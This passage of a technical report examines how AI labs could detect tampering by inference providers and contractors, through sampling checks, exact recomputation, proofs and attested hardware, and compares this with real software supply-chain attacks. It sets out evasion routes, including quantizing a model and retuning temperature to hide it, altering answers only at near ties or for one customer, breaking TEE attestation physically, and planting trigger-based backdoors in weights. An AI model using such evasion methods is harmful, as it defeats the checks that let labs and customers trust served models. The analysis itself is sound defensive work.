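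gap = (s₁ + T · g₁) − (s₂ + T · g₂)

Here s is a token's score, g is its noise and T is the temperature. Subscript 1 marks the token the lab expected, and subscript 2 marks the token the provider returned. Suppose T is 1, the expected token has a score of 9.0 and noise of 0.4, and the returned token has a score of 7.1 and noise of 0.2. The gap is 9.4 − 7.3 = 2.1. Rounding can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied, but it would hardly explain a gap that large.

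The lab averages the gaps over many tokens. The check takes fairly little compute, because a model can process an existing answer three to five times as fast as it can write one.

| Change by the provider | How well the method detected it |
|---|---|
| Weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 | Almost perfectly within 300 tokens |
| The model's stored record of the conversation so far (its cache) kept in 8 bits | Reliably after roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens |
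| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Reliably for Llama 3.1 8B, but not for Qwen3-30B-A3B when the lab allowed for different GPUs |
| A random choice between the top two tokens, 1% of the time | The same pattern as for temperature |

The Qwen results improved when the lab used the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider. Giving more weight to rare large gaps when averaging also helped. A provider could try to evade detection by quantizing the model and then adjusting the temperature until its average behaviour looks normal. The method resisted this evasion, which defeated a simpler measure.

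This check works well for changes that affect all of a provider's traffic. It is weaker against a provider changing one word in one answer, because the provider can wait for a near tie between two tokens, where ordinary rounding would cause the same mismatch. The provider also has to share its seeds and sampling method. A lab can do without the seeds by requesting answers at temperature zero, where the model always picks the top token, but a dishonest provider could then tamper only with answers at other temperatures.

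Karvonen and colleagues also tested a version in which the provider sends a compressed record of the model's internal activity with each answer. This version detected 4-bit weights from two tokens. But the record proves only that the activity fits the text. A provider could write any answer, run it through the correct model and send the genuine record that results.

### Recomputing an answer exactly

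A lab can't reliably check a provider's answer by re-running the prompt and looking for an exact match, because the same prompt can produce different answers even at temperature zero. Researchers at Thinking Machines, an AI company, sent Qwen3-235B the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers.

The main reason is that a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch keeps changing. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a GPU adding four numbers for each request. For one request, the GPU splits the sum between two processing units and calculates (a + b) + (c + d). For four, it gives each unit whole requests and calculates each sum as ((a + b) + c) + d. As in training, a different order can change the rounding. If this changes even one token, everything the model writes afterwards may change too.

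Batch-invariant code removes this effect by adding the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. It is slower, because no single order is the fastest for every size.

Thinking Machines released batch-invariant code in September 2025. mbgsec's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) quotes the company's timings for a test job, which took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. The improved version took 61.5% longer than the ordinary software, or about 38% fewer tokens per second.

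LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reduced the extra time for deterministic inference to an average of 34.35%, or about 26% fewer tokens per second. The average comes from six measurements of an 8-billion-parameter model on a single GPU. LMSYS still recommended deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

The slowdown can be much greater on large models. Zhao and colleagues found that the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, a popular serving program, reduced throughput by up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request that needed a repeatable answer slowed down ten others in its batch, and total throughput fell by 56%. It proposes generating tokens at full speed, checking them afterwards with repeatable code, and redoing any that fail.

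Better engineering may remove most of this slowdown. DeepSeek wrote its own batch-invariant kernels, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calls the performance overhead "minimal". *Detent* (2026) keeps the mix of requests from affecting which kernel the server picks, and claims "near-stock speed" in its subtitle.

Zhao and colleagues kept the fast kernels by fixing the batch size. Most of these kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch size doesn't change. The system processes each prompt alone, then fills every batch up to 256 places with dummy entries while generating the output. It achieved 15% to 324% more throughput than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It suits busy servers best, since a server with one active user would waste the other 255 places.

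The approach in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) is to record the batch size instead of making it irrelevant. An auditor who knows the batch size at every step, the type of GPU, the exact weights, the software versions and how the provider divided the model among GPUs can usually reproduce the answer bit for bit. The provider can keep its ordinary fast code.

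Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates several types of NVIDIA GPU on an ordinary processor, so the auditor may not need the same hardware. In one test on a small model, all 71 million intermediate values matched. The approach fails when a kernel adds numbers in whatever order they arrive, as some kernels for quantized models do. Kimi-K2-Thinking was the only model tested that could not be reproduced for this reason.

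Recording the batch size can also help reveal whether a provider secretly ran extra work in the same batch. The extra work would usually change the rounding, so the recomputed answer would no longer match. This check would miss the extra work if the provider used batch-invariant code.

Integers avoid the rounding problem because adding them in a different order never changes the total. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) converts a model's weights to integers and uses only integer arithmetic while the model runs. A small Qwen model gave identical bits on ARM and x86 processors. GLM-4.5-Air, with about 107 billion parameters, gave the same result on three networked machines as on one.

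This is still far from commercial serving. The integer version of GLM-4.5-Air takes up 427 gigabytes, about twice the size of its 16-bit weights. Karim claims no gain in speed, has shown matching results on a GPU for only one matrix operation, and leaves a guarantee against dishonest servers to future work.

### Proving that an answer is close enough

Recomputation requires the weights, which a lab has but its customers usually don't. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu et al., 2026) describes a system that lets an outside auditor check a provider without seeing the model. The system requires proof only that a run stayed within an allowed numerical distance of a precise one, not that the two match exactly.

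1. The provider publishes a hash that commits it to a full-precision version of the model.
2. As the model answers, the provider records its scores at each choice of token. It sends a hash of this record along with the answer.
3. The auditor, posing as an ordinary customer, receives the answer and then demands a proof.
4. The provider repeats the computation in high precision, with the same tokens, and proves how far the recorded scores were from the precise ones.

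The distance compares two sets of probabilities for the next token, p and q:

distance = ½ · Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The distance is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they have no tokens in common. The auditor flags an answer if too many of its choices exceed a distance limit. With a limit of 0.1, an honest 16-bit run of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 exceeded it at 0.017% of choices, an 8-bit version at 1.7%, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, secretly substituted for the larger model, at 11%.

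A single check caught between 42% and 99% of answers from a substituted model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of answers from an 8-bit version. Guo and colleagues argue that low rates are good enough, because the auditor can repeat the check. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and each check catches only 1% of the bad answers, the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of catching the provider is

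N = log(0.05) / log(1 − 0.10 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000

Keeping the records reduced throughput by 0.3% to 1.0%. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long to produce as the original answer, but a few thousand proofs are a tiny part of a large provider's workload. The prototype needs no special GPUs, but it does rely on trusted hardware because it produced its proofs inside an Intel trusted execution environment (TEE).

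The system is designed to catch providers that cheat to save money. Guo and colleagues assume that such a provider cheats on at least 10% of requests, and they exclude attackers willing to use extra computing power to serve a different model. A saboteur may well be willing to do that, and may need to change very few answers.

### Attested hardware

A TEE can show a lab what a server is running before the server answers anything. On a GPU server, the process goes roughly as follows:

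1. The processor starts an isolated virtual machine and hashes the software that it loads.
2. The GPU signs a statement about its own firmware and security settings, using a key from the chipmaker. The virtual machine checks the statement and sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU.
3. The software in the virtual machine hashes the weights before loading them.
4. The lab sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report. The hardware signs a report that contains this number and the hashes.
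5. The lab checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the versions it approved. Only then does it send the key that decrypts the weights.

The attestation report can cover hidden instructions and wrapper code as well as weights, if the machine hashes them too. Customers still need to know that they are connected to the attested machine, because a provider could attest one server and send their requests to another. The simplest solution is to end the encrypted connection inside the isolated machine.

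Usually, an ordinary processor hashes the weights and then copies them to the GPU, and someone might alter them in between. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, by two Intel researchers, proposes hashing the weights on the GPU itself, as Sentry does. Its design can also recheck a single layer without hashing the whole model again. But the paper lists attestation and tamper-proof checking as future features that depend on TDX Connect, Intel's secure link between isolated machines and GPUs. Without them, someone who controls the server could alter the hashing program.

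Attested GPUs are already on the market. Microsoft's Azure began renting out isolated machines with NVIDIA H100 GPUs in 2024, and Google Cloud offers similar ones. But a cloud company that sells this service doesn't necessarily use it to serve a lab's models. Guo and colleagues report a slowdown of about 20% on an H100 and say that only certain NVIDIA hardware is supported. For a lab like Anthropic, which uses several makers' chips, attested NVIDIA servers would cover only part of the traffic.

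Physical attacks are a more serious weakness. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to monitor the encrypted traffic between its processor and its memory. The researchers recovered secret keys that Intel's hardware uses to sign attestation reports, and showed that an attacker could use them to get around NVIDIA's GPU protection as well. Two other attacks published that autumn, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on servers with an older type of memory. Intel and AMD do not count physical attacks among the threats these products protect against.

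A serving provider has that physical access, so a valid attestation report from a dishonest provider is weaker evidence than it seems. Attestation is more useful against an employee or intruder who can log in to the servers but can't enter the data centre.

### One altered answer in 10,000

Suppose a provider alters one answer in 10,000, and the lab recomputes k answers at random, with exact matching that would expose any change. The chance of finding at least one altered answer is

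P = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^k

For a 95% chance, k has to be about 30,000, regardless of how many answers the provider serves, as long as that total is much larger than the sample. Cankaya estimates that recomputing 32,000 exchanges of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, would take about 3.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. At 400 trillion operations a second, one GPU would need about 27 hours, which a lab could easily afford.

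Less sensitive checks are much less practical at this rate of tampering. The table uses exact matching and the lowest detection rates from the *IMMACULATE* experiments.

| Type of check | Chance of recognizing an altered answer | Checks for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recomputation | 100% | About 30,000 |
| *IMMACULATE*, substituted model | 42% | About 71,000 |
| *IMMACULATE*, 8-bit version | 1.3% | About 2.3 million |

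False alarms would also be a problem in the last case. Guo and colleagues estimate a false-alarm rate below one in 100,000, so 2.3 million checks could produce up to 23 false alarms alongside about three real detections.

Even 30,000 checks may not be enough if the provider targets particular customers. Suppose it alters answers only for one government department, and the altered answers make up one in ten million of all answers. The lab would need about 30 million random checks. Test prompts would be even less useful, because the lab's own account would never receive an altered answer.

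The targeted department is in a much better position to notice tampering. If the provider alters 5% of the department's answers, having 59 randomly chosen answers recomputed gives a 95% chance of finding an altered one. The department would need to keep the answers it received and the details needed to repeat them, such as the seed and the batch size. It couldn't safely rely on the provider's logs instead, because a dishonest provider could send one answer and record another. Some customers would also have to let the lab see confidential prompts, unless the checks ran on an isolated machine.

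### Evidence that would settle the matter

A lab and a provider could run a blind trial on real servers. A small team would secretly change the precision, the hidden instructions, the sampling or the answers to a single test customer, at rates from one in ten to one in 10,000. A second team would try to find the changes while the provider continued its normal upgrades and moved work between different kinds of chip. The upgrades matter because people would soon ignore a check that raised an alarm after every one.

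The other missing figure is the overhead of exact recomputation for a frontier model in ordinary use. Most published measurements come from small models or from open ones on a few GPUs. If a provider could log everything needed for an exact replay with a few percent overhead, a lab could require the logs as a condition of hosting its model and let customers submit the answers they received for checking. These checks would not depend on anyone keeping the servers physically secure, and attestation could supplement them.

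## What would have stopped the real supply chain attacks?

Nobody has published a blind trial of tampering with a frontier lab's data, kernels or serving, but ordinary software has a long record of real attacks in which someone altered a product on its way from the maker to the users. Most of the makers later explained what happened, so we can ask which of the four approaches would have helped.

### Five attacks before 2026

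SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. Intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russian foreign intelligence, were inside the company by September 2019. In February 2020 they installed malware on the machine that compiled Orion. When a build started, the malware swapped one source file for an altered copy and then put the original back, so developers who read the source code saw nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the altered build and sent it out as an ordinary update.

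Almost 18,000 customers received the backdoor, and it went unnoticed for more than eight months. The security company FireEye found it in December 2020 while investigating a break-in to its own systems. That investigation began after staff questioned an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account.

Codecov makes a tool that measures how much of a program its tests cover. Customers ran its upload script inside their own build systems, often downloading a fresh copy each time. An attacker used a mistake in Codecov's packaging to extract a credential, and from 31 January 2021 repeatedly altered the script to send customers' passwords and keys to an outside server. On 1 April a customer compared the hash of the downloaded script with the one Codecov published on GitHub and found that they didn't match. Every customer could have made the same comparison during the previous two months.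 The altered script exposed the key that HashiCorp, another software company, used to sign its products, and HashiCorp had to replace it.

The attack on PyTorch in December 2022 came closer to AI development, since labs use PyTorch to train models. The project's nightly version, an unfinished release for developers, needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own server. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public repository for Python software. The standard installer chose the public copy, so the attacker did not have to break into PyTorch. People who used that installer to get the Linux nightly version between 25 and 30 December also installed a program that collected their files and keys. The project learned of the malicious package on 30 December but did not state in its notice who had found it.

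XZ Utils is a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, and one volunteer maintained it for years. A contributor using the name Jia Tan appeared in 2021, did useful work, and gradually gained the right to publish releases. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with a backdoor that affected SSH, the standard program for logging in to servers remotely. Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as test files. The instructions that activated it were only in the release archives, which Linux distributors download and compile.

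Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the XZ backdoor after about five weeks, because logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long. It had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used Linux systems, but not their stable releases. Testers could not have triggered the backdoor without a particular secret key. The backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues imagined in a classifier would work in much the same way.

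Ultralytics publishes popular image-recognition software. In December 2024 an outsider proposed a code change that tricked the project's automated release system into adding a cryptocurrency miner to the package. The release stayed on PyPI for about 12 hours, until users noticed that the package did not match the source code on GitHub. The company's replacement contained the miner too. Two days later, the attacker published two more malicious versions with an access token that nobody had revoked. Publishing records helped investigators tell the two rounds apart, because only the first had come through the project's own release system.

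### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source library that connects applications to AI services from many companies. The attack on it began with Trivy, a security scanner. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* traces the attack to 19 March, when attackers changed the version labels for Trivy's automated checks on GitHub to point to a malicious release. Five days later, LiteLLM's release pipeline, the automated system that builds, checks and publishes the library, downloaded and ran Trivy.

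Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three weaknesses that made this possible. The pipeline did not pin Trivy to an exact version, so it accepted whatever version was current. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment. That environment also held long-lived credentials for publishing releases, so Trivy could read them even though it only needed to scan for security flaws.

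The attackers then bypassed the pipeline and uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the first upload at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. Both versions searched the user's machine for cloud credentials, SSH keys and database passwords and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. The source code on GitHub was unchanged.

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, LiteLLM about 40 minutes, and Snyk about three hours. PyPI's figure is the most reliable because PyPI runs the index and quarantined the packages. By its timeline, the first report arrived after 1 hour and 19 minutes, so the whole exposure cannot have lasted only 40 minutes.

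People and automated systems downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM is usually installed about 1,700 times a minute, which would have meant roughly 260,000 installations in that time, so PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installations were taking the latest version automatically. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected because it pinned its dependencies.

A bug in the malware helped to expose the attack. It made the malware start copies of itself endlessly until the machine crashed, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026). Callum McMahon, whose account is linked in Willison's *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (2026), used Claude to confirm the malicious code in an isolated environment and reported it to PyPI, which received 13 reports in all. Without the bug, the packages might have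 stayed up much longer.

### The breach at Mercor

Mercor, which supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, used LiteLLM and told Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have Mercor's data. Researchers attribute the LiteLLM attack to a different group, TeamPCP, and it is unclear how Lapsus$ got the data.

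Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to its contractors in June, confirms part of this account. The rest comes only from the gang's claims or anonymous reports.

| Question | What the companies have confirmed | What others have claimed |
|---|---|---|
| How long did the intruder have access? | From 24 to 30 March, to some of Mercor's systems | No competing account |
| How much did the intruder take? | Personal data of some contractors; Mercor has not confirmed a total | Lapsus$ claimed up to four terabytes in one report and "hundreds of gigabytes" in another |
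| Did it include the labs' data? | Mercor describes a "limited impact" on customer data | Unconfirmed reports mention customers' datasets and details of secret projects |
| Did anyone alter training data? | Neither confirmed nor ruled out | No claim found |

The two figures for the stolen data come from Nolan and from The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM*. Lapsus$ also published samples that appeared to include Slack messages and recordings of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Based on these samples, the gang probably had some genuine data, but they don't establish how much it stole.

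Mercor later attributed the limited effect on customers to many of them having contractors work on the customers' own platforms, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. That is plausible, and it is also a reason to have contractors work this way, because a lab that keeps the work on its own systems doesn't lose it when a vendor is breached.

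Meta suspended its work with Mercor after the breach, while OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). OpenAI continued its Mercor projects while it checked whether the breach had exposed its proprietary datasets, and said the breach did not affect its users' data, according to Benzinga's *Meta halts work with Mercor after major breach while ChatGPT parent OpenAI*. Meta later ended the relationship after a security review, Teiss reports. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published what it found.

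A search found no report that anyone altered training data. The public evidence doesn't rule it out, though, because Mercor's notice covers only what the intruder downloaded. The intruder had access to Mercor's systems for six days, and nobody has said publicly whether that access included permission to change datasets awaiting delivery.

A lab that had hashed each delivery on arrival could confirm on its own that nothing received before 24 March had changed since. To check deliveries made during or after the intrusion, it would need to compare them with the vendor's earlier copies or the contractors' original submissions. Even without tampering, the labs had good reason to worry about theft, since information from the breach reportedly helped outsiders access Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

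### Malicious packages with valid provenance

In the March attack on LiteLLM, the packages had not come through the project's usual pipeline, which was an obvious clue. PyPI recommends Trusted Publishers, which gives the pipeline a short-lived credential for each release and lets users see where the release came from, and LiteLLM adopted it. Later attackers got around this kind of protection by taking over the pipeline itself.

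On 11 May 2026, attackers took control of the pipeline of TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for building websites. In six minutes they published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages on npm, the JavaScript counterpart of PyPI, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) calls this the first documented npm attack in which malware carried valid SLSA level 3 provenance.

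The attestations were accurate. Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* explains that TanStack's real release workflow published the packages and that nobody had changed the workflow's instructions. The attackers had contaminated a cache that the workflow reused, then taken its short-lived credential from memory while it ran. Keeping builds apart is one of the main requirements of level 3, so the packages had level 3 attestations even though that protection had failed.

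In a check of its own exposure, LiteLLM reported that the same wave of attacks hit more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including a client library from the French AI lab Mistral. SANS Internet Storm Center notes that the credential stealer did not work in Mistral's npm packages because the attackers assembled it incorrectly.

Three weeks later, an attacker took over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and used it to add malicious code to several of the company's repositories without code review. Red Hat's pipeline built the code and published at least 32 packages with valid provenance, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. This time the provenance was also accurate about the source code, because the malicious code was in Red Hat's repositories.

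LiteLLM was attacked again on 21 October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the second attack to a configuration file that the company accidentally made public in May. The file contained the master key to an experimental tool for running AI agents. Staff quickly removed the file and noted that they had to revoke the key, but they never did. More than four months later, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub token with the full powers of the organisation's owner.

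The attacker then stole two engineers' tokens and tried to change the repository that controls releases. Approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch the rules off. A release normally also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed that rule earlier that week to speed up releases, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

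LiteLLM's pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version, 1.107.0. It was on PyPI for about an hour and 45 minutes. The Docker images took almost an hour longer to remove, partly because staff had to wake the people who had access. Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

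### How each approach would have done

The table gives judgements made in hindsight, on the assumption that the maker or its users had applied each measure properly and acted on the result. "Re-run" means compiling the product again on an independent, clean machine and comparing the results before release.

| Case | Sign and record | Re-run | Less access | Test the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
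| SolarWinds, 2020 | Made traceable, to SolarWinds itself | Prevented | Prevented, if it kept intruders off the build machine | No effect; the backdoor lay dormant for up to two weeks |
| Codecov, 2021 | Prevented, for customers who checked the hash | No effect; the script needed no build | Prevented | Shortened, if the test monitored outgoing traffic |
| PyTorch nightly, 2022 | Prevented, if the installer checked the hash | No effect; PyTorch's own build was sound | No effect; anyone could upload the fake | Shortened |
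| XZ Utils, 2024 | Made traceable, to a false name | Prevented, if the rebuild used the public repository | No effect; the attacker was a maintainer | Shortened; slow logins exposed it |
| Ultralytics, 2024 | Made traceable | Prevented | Prevented | Shortened |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Prevented, if users refused releases from outside the pipeline | Prevented | Prevented | Shortened; crashes exposed it |
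| TanStack, May 2026 | Made traceable | Prevented | Prevented | Shortened |
| Red Hat, June 2026 | Made traceable | No effect; the source was already malicious | Prevented, if one account could not bypass review | Shortened |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Made traceable | Prevented | Prevented | Shortened |

Restricting access has the best results in the table, but the comparison makes it look more effective than it would be in practice. It is easy to say that a credential should not have been there once investigators know an attacker used it, but a company has thousands of credentials and doesn't know beforehand which one matters. LiteLLM had spent months separating its build steps and replacing long-lived secrets, but it forgot one key, and someone found it.

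### Signatures and stolen credentials

Signing worked well against attackers who replaced a file outside the normal process, as in the Codecov case, but badly against attackers who controlled the process. SolarWinds, TanStack, Red Hat and LiteLLM all unintentionally put valid signatures or attestations on malicious software. A lab that accepts a contractor's delivery because its signature is valid is trusting every account and machine that can trigger the contractor's pipeline.

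The Red Hat attacker's changes were outside the normal, reviewed history of the code, so users could have rejected the packages, despite their valid provenance, by accepting only builds from a reviewed branch. This would have worked only if the attestation identified the branch, and it requires users to check what an attestation contains, not just whether one exists.

Short-lived credentials reduce the damage from theft but don't eliminate it. If LiteLLM had used them, the publishing credentials stolen in March would have expired within minutes or hours. They did not prevent the attack on TanStack, where the attackers stole a credential while it was still valid.

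Two-person approval at first stopped LiteLLM's October attacker, who could not get the change to the release repository approved. It then failed because one account could switch it off. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have removed the physical-device rule in the same way, even if the company had not relaxed it. No single account at a lab should therefore be able to change both the training code and the rules for approving changes. Judging from the record, the rules also seem most at risk when people are in a hurry.

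### How people found the attacks

Luck played a large part in detecting these attacks. Freund found the backdoor while measuring performance, and LiteLLM's users noticed the March malware because it crashed their machines. FireEye was competent as well as lucky, but it found the SolarWinds backdoor only because the intruders had used it against FireEye, itself a security company. If they had left FireEye alone, the backdoor could have gone undetected well into 2021.

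Codecov's customer, by contrast, found the altered script through a routine check. Deliberate scanning has also improved. Kurmi (2026) reports that an AI-based scanner at the security company StepSecurity detected the TanStack attack. Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that an outside researcher reported the attack within 20 to 26 minutes of the malicious packages being published.

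Exposure times have fallen from months at SolarWinds and Codecov to hours or minutes in the 2026 cases. This is partly due to better defenses, since PyPI now has a button for reporting malware and can quarantine packages. But the recent attackers were also easier to notice because they wanted as many credentials as possible in a short time, whereas the SolarWinds and XZ attackers wanted to stay hidden. A contractor who tampered with a model would probably also want to stay hidden, and the XZ backdoor took five weeks to find even though its code was public.

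PyPI's main advice to developers is to use a "dependency cooldown", which makes the installer ignore any version released within, say, the last three days. This gives others time to find malware. A three-day cooldown would have protected users from the Ultralytics and TanStack attacks and both LiteLLM attacks, but not from SolarWinds or XZ. Cooldowns also delay security fixes, so PyPI recommends an exception for those.

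### Independent rebuilding

Rebuilding would have prevented six of the nine attacks in the table, and it doesn't require knowing what the attacker intended. SolarWinds adopted this defense after it was attacked. It began building its software in several separate environments and comparing the results, so that an intruder would have to compromise all of them in the same way.

Debian has taken exact rebuilding furthest, and more than 96% of its packages now rebuild identically. Its volunteers spent over a decade removing small differences, such as dates and file orders that compilers had copied into the finished program. Debian's result shows that the method can work across tens of thousands of programs by different people, which was far from obvious when the project began.

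Rebuilding the program and comparing the results would not have caught the XZ backdoor, because two machines compiling the malicious release archive would have produced the same backdoored program. Someone had to compare the archive with the public repository to find the extra instructions. Few people did, because release archives normally contain some generated files that the repository lacks, and the attacker hid the instructions among those files. A lab that rebuilds a contractor's work likewise has to check that the inputs are the ones it approved.

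### How far the comparison with models holds

The lessons about pinning, credentials and approval apply unchanged to the ordinary software used in AI development. Labs run PyTorch, Python packages and release pipelines, and an intruder who came in through one of them could alter data or weights directly. A contractor's kernels and the code around a served model are also ordinary software.

These controls also apply to model weights stored as files. A hash detects a swapped checkpoint as reliably as it detected Codecov's altered script. The next step, working out whether a change is harmful, is different for weights.

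Reviewers can read source code line by line, and if they have the original version for comparison, they can usually find a change in an afternoon. Once McMahon suspected LiteLLM, he could open the package, find the file that did not belong and confirm what it did, all on the same day. Weights are harder to check because they consist of billions of numbers, none of which means anything alone. Entrants in Jane Street's contest had the original weights for comparison and still failed to solve two of the large models.

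Accidents like those that exposed software attacks are also less likely to expose a tampered model. Stolen passwords have to leave the machine, a cryptocurrency miner uses electricity, and the XZ backdoor slowed down logins. A backdoor in the weights needs no extra code or network connection. The model does the same amount of arithmetic per token whether or not the trigger is present, so someone like Freund would have no half-second delay to notice.

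Public packages also have many more users than contractors' deliveries do. The March attack on LiteLLM reached enough machines that 13 people reported it within hours. A custom dataset or compressed checkpoint goes to only one lab. Waiting three days before using it would achieve nothing, because nobody else would be testing it in the meantime.

Rebuilding is harder to apply to AI development than signing is. A Debian package usually compiles in minutes, so volunteers can do it twice. A frontier training run takes months, and the reproducible software behind OPEN-1B ran several times slower than normal. Quantization is the step most like compiling a program. Retraining on a vendor's poisoned examples would reproduce the tampering, just as recompiling the malicious XZ archive would reproduce its backdoor.

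Recovery also differs. LiteLLM's users could delete the bad version, install an older one and replace their passwords. A lab that found poisoned data in a finished model might have to go back to a checkpoint from before the data entered and repeat all the training since then. If the lab had used the model to write training data for its successors, it would have to check those models too.

The record of software supply chain attacks includes only those that someone found. People discovered two of them, the XZ backdoor and the March attack on LiteLLM, through side effects that a tampered model might not have. Users found the Codecov and Ultralytics attacks by comparing what they had downloaded with the code on GitHub, but a vendor's custom dataset has no public original to compare it with. The record is therefore a better guide to how outsiders get in than to how often a lab would catch them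 tampering with a model.
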